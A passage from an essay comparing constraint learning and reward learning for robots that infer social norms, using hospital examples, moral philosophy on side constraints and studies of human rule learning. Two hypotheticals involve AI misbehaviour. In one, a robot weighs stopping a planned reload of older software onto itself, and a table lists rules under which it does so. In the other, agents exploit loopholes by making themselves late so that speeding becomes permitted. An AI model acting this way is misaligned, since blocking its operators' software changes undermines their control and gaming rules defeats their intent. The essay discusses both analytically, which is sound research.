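Some of the false norms were coincidences. The cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was that dirty and inferred that moving then was forbidden. Other false norms overlapped with true ones, and the learner couldn't use one to explain away another because it updated its belief in each norm separately. The learner also underestimated a true norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed.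 The learner treated these failures as evidence against the duty, and its belief in the norm averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps.

### A convention or a common goal?

If everyone helps to keep a river clean, they may be following a norm, or they may all want a clean river. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner separates the two by assuming that each agent wants apples for itself, so it attributes to norms any shared behaviour that goes against the individual's own interest. Their main experiments don't include agents who share a goal, so they don't test whether the learner could recognise a shared goal. This would be hard to test because the norms in the simulation benefited the whole group. Agents who followed them collected more apples in total and kept more of the orchards alive.

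One clue that agents are following a norm is that their behaviour depends on their roles. If only the agents dressed as cleaners clean the river, even when a farmer is standing closer, a division of labour explains this better than a shared wish for clean water. Another clue is whether the behaviour continues when its purpose disappears. Suppose hospital couriers always leave the lift free at lunchtime, when visitors arrive. On a day when the hospital is closed to visitors, couriers who only wanted to help visitors would use the lift, while couriers following a rule might still take the stairs.

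A convention also depends on what other people do. Couriers who keep left in a corridor only because everyone else does will switch sides when enough newcomers keep right, but couriers who keep left to avoid a hot pipe won't. To tell these cases apart, the designers need recordings from a period when the group's behaviour changed.

Conventions can also start by mistake. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together without any experienced agents. Each learner tried out norms it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence for those norms. The group eventually agreed on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. If robots learn norms by watching each other, one robot's false inference could become a convention they all follow.

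### Regularities that aren't norms

Alcaraz makes three objections to an IRL method by Scheutz and Little that derives obligations from observed behaviour. The first is that the method can't distinguish norms from conveniences. A shopper who takes an item is obliged to pay for it, but someone going to the tenth floor has no duty to take the lift, even if everyone does. The second is that it assumes nobody in the data is behaving badly, though a human may never check this. The third is that, unless someone supplies meaningful symbols, it produces rules such as "If you visited state x, you ought to visit state y", which are hard to read and even harder to check when many of them are false.

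ICRL correctly infers no rule in the lift example, for the same reason that it leaves the couriers' unused basement open. If the lift takes 2 minutes and the stairs take 6, a model with a reward of minus one per minute and β = 1 already predicts that 98% of people will take the lift, so no rule is needed to explain their choice. Paying in a shop is different because customers give up money they could have kept. The same reasoning lets ICRL learn a prohibition that nobody breaks, which Alcaraz's review describes as difficult for methods that only observe behaviour.

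This answer still depends on knowing the reward, since office workers who take the stairs for exercise would make the lift look forbidden. Self-interest can also look like respect for a norm. A shopper may pay because it is right or because a guard is watching. Knoks and Slavkovik stress that the moral and self-interested standards are separate even when they recommend the same action. Recordings from a shop with no guard would help to distinguish the two motives, much as a larger saving helps to distinguish a ban from a dislike.

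Soft constraints and separate records for each person partly answer the objection about bad actors, but they work best when violations are rare or come from a few people. If most of the recorded people behave badly, the program needs other evidence, such as complaints or a person's judgement of the recordings.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner represents norms in terms of apples, territory and roles, so a person can read them and reject the one about moving near a dirty river. The researchers had to supply those terms and the list of candidate norms. In 2024 they also suggested that a language model could provide the initial probabilities. A model trained on human writing might give a rule about theft a much higher probability than a rule about standing still near dirty water, so it would take stronger evidence for the learner to mistake a coincidence for a norm.

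Written rules have their own weakness, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. Suppose a driverless tram may speed only when it is running late. It could wait at a stop to pick up extra passengers, become late, and then speed legally. In one of Alcaraz's simulations, a taxi delayed its trip until the evening, when the rules allowed it to drive fast. Alcaraz argues that an agent trained on demonstrations shouldn't learn this trick if the demonstrators never use it. That is plausible for a program that copies behaviour, but an ICRL program learns a rule and then makes its own plans, so it could discover the trick itself.

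Even an accurate account of what people do may be the wrong standard for a machine. Alcaraz cites a study which found that people hold humans and artificial agents to different moral standards. A patient who is happy for a nurse to check on them at night may object to a robot doing the same, and recordings of nurses wouldn't reveal this.

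## Do constraint learners recover values about process that reward learners miss?

A patient may want a robot to knock even when walking straight in would disturb nobody. Whether constraint learners are better than reward learners at recovering values like this depends on three separate questions:

- Can a constraint represent a process value that a reward can't?
- Would a program find that value in people's behaviour?
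- Would the program also learn why people hold the value?

A constraint might express a rule that no program would ever infer. Even a program that infers the right rule might not learn the rule's purpose.

### Side constraints

The argument for constraints has a precedent in moral philosophy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick understood rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights*, 2022). He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", on which we should minimise violations. Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) illustrates the difference with a case in which someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. Under a utilitarianism of rights, you should kill the one, because one violation is better than two, whereas a side constraint forbids killing the one, however many other killings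 that would prevent.

A hard constraint works in much the same way, because no amount of reward can make up for breaking it. But a CMDP also limits the expected total cost, and Nozick objected to adding up violations.

Suppose that at midnight the hospital will reload an older version of the robot's software, and the robot will then cross a patient's room five times before morning. The robot can stop the reload with a switch, but it must cross the room to reach it. In a second case, the corridor door is about to lock, so human couriers will cross the room five times, and the key is on the far side of the room. The table shows what the robot should do now under each rule.

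| Rule | To prevent five crossings by the robot | To prevent five crossings by couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Side constraint | Stay out | Stay out |
| At most one crossing by the robot | Cross | May cross |
| At most one crossing by anyone | Cross | Cross |
| No crossings by the robot, in total | No permitted plan | Stay out |
| Never choose to enter, checked at each step | Stay out | Stay out |
| Large penalty for each crossing by the robot | Cross | Stay out |

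A budget of one crossing does not match a side constraint. In the first case, it requires the robot to break the rule, since five crossings would exceed the limit. A total ban is a better match, but it gives no guidance when some violation is unavoidable. The closest match is a ban that the program applies to each choice as it comes up. If the constraint counts every disturbance in the hospital, no matter who causes it, it becomes a utilitarianism of rights with a limit.

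Discounting can hide the difference between a penalty and a constraint. With γ = 0.99, five crossings about 200 steps from now count as only 0.67 of a crossing today, so a robot with a penalty would not cross now to prevent them. It would cross if they were due much sooner.

Philosophers disagree about the first case. Some think you may break a rule once to avoid breaking it more often yourself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* lists this among the unsettled questions. The second case is less controversial among people who accept side constraints.

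### Putting the act into the outcome

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialize" a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes the same acts right. The usual method is to count any feature of an act that matters under the theory as part of the outcome. If breaking promises is wrong, for example, then "a promise has been broken" is a bad consequence. James Dreier described this method in 1993, in a passage that Brown quotes, and Douglas Portmore and others have developed the approach since.

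A programmer can add a bit to the state that records whether the robot knocked, then penalize the robot if it didn't. The outcome now includes that history, so a reward for outcomes can also cover process.

Reproducing a side constraint takes a further step. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so under a neutral ranking of outcomes, he should break his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that consequentializers usually reply with a ranking that depends on who is choosing. On their view, Abe should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises.

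For absolute prohibitions, Dreier proposed a negative weight that takes priority over everything else, so the program would first compare the number of violations and use the ordinary reward only to break ties. This still fails the midnight reload test, because the program would choose one crossing over five. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a version in which value can depend on the time as well as the agent. If the robot gives infinite weight to a crossing it is choosing now, but not to later ones, it stays out. This reward reproduces the ban that checks each step, but it is not a single fixed reward, because the weight on each crossing changes over time.

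A general method, which the encyclopedia calls the Footian Procedure, is to rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one. Where this works, the ranking always agrees with the verdicts about which acts are permitted. But someone has to supply those verdicts first, so the procedure can show that a suitable reward exists without helping a program find it.

### Brown's limits

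Brown argued that some moral theories can't be consequentialized. He defined consequentialism broadly, as any theory on which right acts are always those that bring about the best available world according to one complete ranking. He then proved that a theory has this form exactly when it meets three conditions.

**Agent neutrality** requires that which of the available worlds are right not depend on who is choosing. Side constraints break this condition. If you violate a right in one world and I violate one in another, a side constraint tells each of us to choose the world in which the other person is the violator. We could instead rank worlds by the chooser's own violations, just as two runners can both aim at "winning". Brown replies that many different rankings would then fit equally well, because nobody ever has to compare a world from my position with a world from yours. There would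 be no single good that everyone ought to maximise.

The **no moral dilemmas** condition requires that at least one option be right in every situation. A theory with several absolute prohibitions may break this condition, because every option could violate one of them.

Under **Dominance**, if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second can't become right in any other situation that includes the first. Brown gives an example of a theory that violates this by permitting any option with at least 80% of the highest available well-being. Among options worth 120, 100 and 80, the option worth 80 is wrong and the option worth 100 is right. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the option worth 80 becomes right, although the one worth 100 is still available. Everyday courtesy can work like this too. If couriers should leave the best trolley for the next person,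 taking the second-best is fine until someone removes the best.

Agent neutrality and dominance do little to restrict a reward learner. A robot's reward applies only to that robot, so it doesn't have to serve as a ranking for everyone else. The state can also record which trolleys are available, so a reward can penalise taking the best one left. Brown rejects the comparable move for consequentialism because it also allows many rankings, but reward-learning researchers already accept that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

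Dilemmas are different, because hard constraints can forbid every plan, while a reward always selects one. One proposal in the encyclopedia represents dilemmas with a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but numerical rewards can't produce such a ranking. Dreier answers that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, and Brown also doubts that moral dilemmas exist. A designer may still want the robot to recognise an apparent dilemma so that it can stop and call a nurse.

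Finite penalties can handle uncertainty better than hard bans. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own theory so that he can apply decision theory to cases with imperfect information. If a route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a patient's room, a penalty of 50 steps adds only 0.05 steps in expectation, while a hard ban rules the route out. Infinite disvalue would also rule it out, since a thousandth of infinity is still infinite. But a constraint that allows a small chance of violation can handle this case as well as a finite penalty can.

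### Vocabulary, prior and form

Most of the difference in what constraint learners and reward learners can represent disappears once the reward has the same information as the constraint. A constraint learner might still do better in practice because it has a better vocabulary (the features and memory available to it) or a better prior (its assumptions about which rules are likely). The constraint form itself could also help.

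In the hospital where couriers may cross a patient's room after knocking, all five recorded trips include a knock, although walking straight in would save a step. The table shows how probable those trips are under different learned rules, using the maximum entropy model with β = 1. The last column shows what an efficient robot would do on a day when walking straight in still takes 4 steps, but knocking and crossing takes 14 and the corridor takes 16.

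| Learned rule | Probability of the recordings | On the slow day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | Walks in |
| Penalty of 3 for entering without a knock | 0.13 | Walks in |
| Penalty of 6 | 0.20 | Walks in |
| Penalty of 12 | 0.21 | Knocks |
| Ban on entering without a knock | 0.21 | Knocks |

Every rule except the first requires remembering whether the courier has knocked. Adding that memory and a modest penalty makes the recordings about 150 times more probable. Replacing a penalty of 12 with a ban makes almost no difference. The vocabulary therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the original task.

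A penalty of 6 and a ban fit the recordings almost equally well but lead to opposite behaviour on the slow day, so which one the program learns depends on its prior. A reward learner whose prior favours small weights will infer a penalty that is too weak. A learner of hard bans cannot infer a weak penalty, so it makes the robot knock. But a reward learner would do the same if its designers restricted each penalty to either 0 or 1,000.

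In this example, the constraint form acts as a prior that a rule will hold at stakes the program has never seen. This helps when the assumption is right, and it probably explains much of the advantage that learned constraints showed when researchers changed the rewards.

A learner can also combine the vocabulary of rules with the form of a penalty. The learner built by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan infers norms expressed as rules and follows them because it assigns a large penalty to violating them.

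### How people infer what a rule covers

Research on human learning suggests that people readily infer rules about acts. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) asked why people adopt rules narrower than "minimise the bad outcome". Some earlier theories attributed such rules to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar. Nichols and colleagues proposed that people reach them by sound statistical reasoning.

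The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) outlines the experiments, in which participants saw examples of violations of an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When every example described someone causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions and other outcomes of that kind, but not to people who had merely failed to prevent an outcome. They learned that the rule also covered omissions only when the examples included omissions. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer a rule about acts.

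The size principle is the statistical idea that, when several hypotheses fit the evidence, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gains the most support. May (2023) explains it with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*. A friend picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, getting less than 6 every time. Each roll is 5/3 times as likely with a 6-sided die as with a 10-sided one, so the 12 rolls favour the 6-sided die by about 460 to 1.

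The same calculation applies to rules. Suppose a nurse points out violations of a rule about fire doors. The rule might be "don't prop a fire door open", or it might be "don't let a fire door stand open", which also covers people who walk past an open door without closing it. If there are ten ways to break the first rule and twenty to break the second, each example of propping is twice as likely under the first. In general, k examples multiply the odds by

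(size of the wider rule / size of the narrower rule)ᵏ.

Four examples favour the narrower rule by 16 to 1, but one example favours it by only 2 to 1, which seems too little to explain how quickly participants reached their conclusion. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people also have an "overhypothesis", a general expectation about what rules are like. Most rules that people learn concern acts, so they expect the next one to concern acts too.

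Three experiments supported this. Participants who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to interpret a new rule as forbidding people to allow an outcome than those who had learned three rules against producing one. Learning three such rules also had more effect than learning one. In the last experiment, participants who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. Evidence can therefore change people's preference for rules about acts, much as it can change a program's prior.

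Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle on the related question of whom a rule covers. They showed 480 adults an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and learned that each was breaking a rule. They then judged whether ribbon-wearers in the other group were breaking it too.

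| Share of the island in the sampled group | Participants who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 80% | 48% |

The size principle predicts this trend, because four violators in a row from a small minority would be unlikely if the rule covered everyone. But the effect was weaker than the principle implies. With equal starting odds, four examples from a 20% minority favour the narrow rule by 625 to 1, but more than a quarter of participants still applied the rule widely. In a second experiment with 120 children, those aged 7 and 8 responded to the group sizes, while those aged 5 and 6 tended to apply the rule to everyone.

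These results don't carry over directly to ICRL, because participants saw labelled violations, while a constraint learner usually sees permitted behaviour. The size principle leads a child who hears "don't do that" towards narrow rules, but it has the opposite effect on a program that only watches people comply. The recorded trips are draws from the set of permitted trips, so the smallest permitted set that contains them all, and therefore the widest ban, gains the most support. This is why closing the basement raised the probability of the couriers' recordings. The program therefore tends to infer rules that are too broad unless something restrains it.

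*Unspoken Rules* (2018) found a similar contrast in people. Participants who learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while those who learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Those who learned one of each still tended to infer that the rest was allowed, though less so when an action might cause harm. An ICRL program learns mostly from permissions, but its designers usually want it to allow options the demonstrators didn't use. Designers could get evidence closer to what children get by asking nurses to point out violations.

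Even with feedback, people may find particular rules harder to learn than a general strategy of weighing costs and benefits. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, participants faced 13 moral dilemmas and saw how their choices turned out. They learned less when following moral rules led to success than when cost–benefit reasoning did. One proposed explanation is that the same cost–benefit strategy applied to every dilemma, while the relevant rules varied. A program faces a similar difficulty, since learning to knock does not teach it to return a borrowed trolley.

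### Learning the rule without the reason

*Learning social rules* objects that learning a rule is different from understanding it. People who understand a rule can ask what purpose it serves, extend it to new cases where it would serve the same purpose, and change it where it fails. The post's example is a law that gives men but not women the right to vote. A statistical learner could learn the law's scope perfectly well, but it is hard to think of any reasonable purpose for limiting the vote to men.

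Suppose a patient is deaf. A robot that has learned never to enter without knocking will knock, hear no objection and go in. Someone who knows that knocking is meant to warn the patient would flash the light instead. If the purpose is to avoid startling people, a reward learner with a penalty for startled patients might handle this case better than the constraint learner. But if knocking is meant to let patients decide who comes in, the robot needs an answer before it enters, whichever signal it uses.

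Philosophers have a related dispute about consequentializing. Christopher Howard considers a person who refuses to kill one stranger even though the mafia will kill five people if she doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that ranking outcomes by the agent's own violations gives the wrong reason for refusing. It appeals to her wish to avoid doing wrong herself, when the real reason is that the stranger is a person and not a tool. The encyclopedia replies that respect for the stranger could itself explain why she should prefer not to kill. Both accounts recommend the same act, so a recording of the refusal couldn't show which one is right.

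May adds that people sometimes revise a rule without seeing new examples of violations. He suggests that many Americans became more accepting of gay people after a relative or friend came out, because they noticed that they respected one relationship while rejecting others like it. A program that only estimates which acts a community forbids would detect this change only after people's behaviour had shifted, and could not have started it.

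### What a forbidden set leaves out

Some process values are missing from a list of forbidden states and actions because nobody has added the right feature, while others are hard to express as such a list.

| Missing value | Hospital example | What designers could add |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to act | Check on a patient every two hours | A clock, and a ban on letting two hours pass |
| A permission nobody has used | The basement is open to couriers | A third label, "unknown", or a written list of permissions |
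| An exception | Cross the room with an urgent sample | A feature for urgency |
| The ground for an exception | Delay could cost someone's life | A description of the purpose, from people or documents |
| Intention | Entering to deliver, or to look at the patient | A record of the program's goals, for machines only |
| Doing a thing oneself | A patient wants to walk to the window unaided | A record of who did it, and a positive value for it |

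Duties are easy to represent but can be hard to learn, because failed attempts to fulfil them look like indifference. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found this with the farmers, who had to chase the cleaner in order to hand over their payment.

Many moral rules depend on intention. In May's example, you might make a classmate cry on purpose, to create a diversion, or you might set off the fire alarm knowing that it will make the classmate cry. Shaun Nichols argues that the size principle can explain why people learn rules against only intended harm, since the harms people intend are a subset of those they foresee. A video would show the classmate crying in both cases. A robot's designers could test for intention by deleting the step in its plan where the harm helps it reach its goal. If the robot still chooses the same plan, the harm was a side effect. Nobody can edit a human demonstrator's plan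 this way, so the distinction is difficult to learn from human demonstrations.

A ban is a poor way to represent the value of doing something oneself. A rule that robots must not carry patients to the window would protect a patient's independence when they can manage the walk, but leave them stuck in bed when they can't. The patient wants to walk, but would accept help if it became too hard. A reward that depends on who did the walking can express this trade-off more naturally. According to the encyclopedia, an intentional act can have no aim beyond itself, as when someone runs just to run. Values of this kind can therefore be goals as well as limits.

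### An experiment to separate the explanations

No study described so far gives reward learners and constraint learners the same memory and prior, then tests both on human process norms at new stakes. An experiment could do this with a simple computer game in which people run errands in a virtual hospital.

Each errand requires a trolley that belongs to another ward. The player can take it without asking, ask first, or fetch one from a distant store. The trolley is always back before anyone needs it, so the final state is the same in every case. Players earn more for using fewer steps, and asking adds a few. The experimenters would assign them at random to two groups:

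- The rule group learns that the ward forbids taking a trolley without asking.
- The price group learns that taking one without asking costs them the equivalent of 6 steps.

The programs would be given the players' actions and the number of steps, but not these instructions. In the recorded errands, taking the trolley without asking would save either 2 or 4 steps. If players behave like the maximum entropy model with β = 1, those in the price group will take it without asking on about 2% of errands when this saves 2 steps and 12% when it saves 4. Over 50 errands of each kind, that is about 7 violations, compared with few or none in the rule group. The data would contain some evidence about which group is which, although all the stakes are low.

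Eight programs would learn from the same recordings, four learning rewards and four learning constraints. Half of each kind would record whether the player had asked. Half would start with a prior favoring a few severe rules, and the other half with a prior favoring many mild ones. All eight would use the same planning method and allow for the same small rate of human error, so that one careless player couldn't eliminate a real rule.

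The test would raise the saving to 10 and then 40 steps. Players in the price group should take the trolley without asking on about 98% of errands at 10 steps and on nearly all at 40. The rule group might keep asking or start to make exceptions. The experimenters would compare each program's choices with what its group does and with what other people consider acceptable.

If only the programs with a memory succeed, vocabulary is necessary. If reward learners with a prior that favors severe rules do as well as constraint learners with the same prior, the advantage came from the prior. The constraint form would explain the advantage only if constraint learners still did better than reward learners with the same vocabulary and prior. A program that always predicts a ban would do well on the rule group and badly on the price group, so its score should count both.

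Two trials could test what else the programs had learned. In one, taking a trolley without asking would prevent five other players from doing the same. This would distinguish a program that treats asking as a side constraint from one that tries to minimise the total number of violations. In the other, the ward would put up a note inviting everyone to use the trolley. People who understand that asking is a way of getting consent would probably stop asking, but a program that had learned only "ask first" would keep asking.
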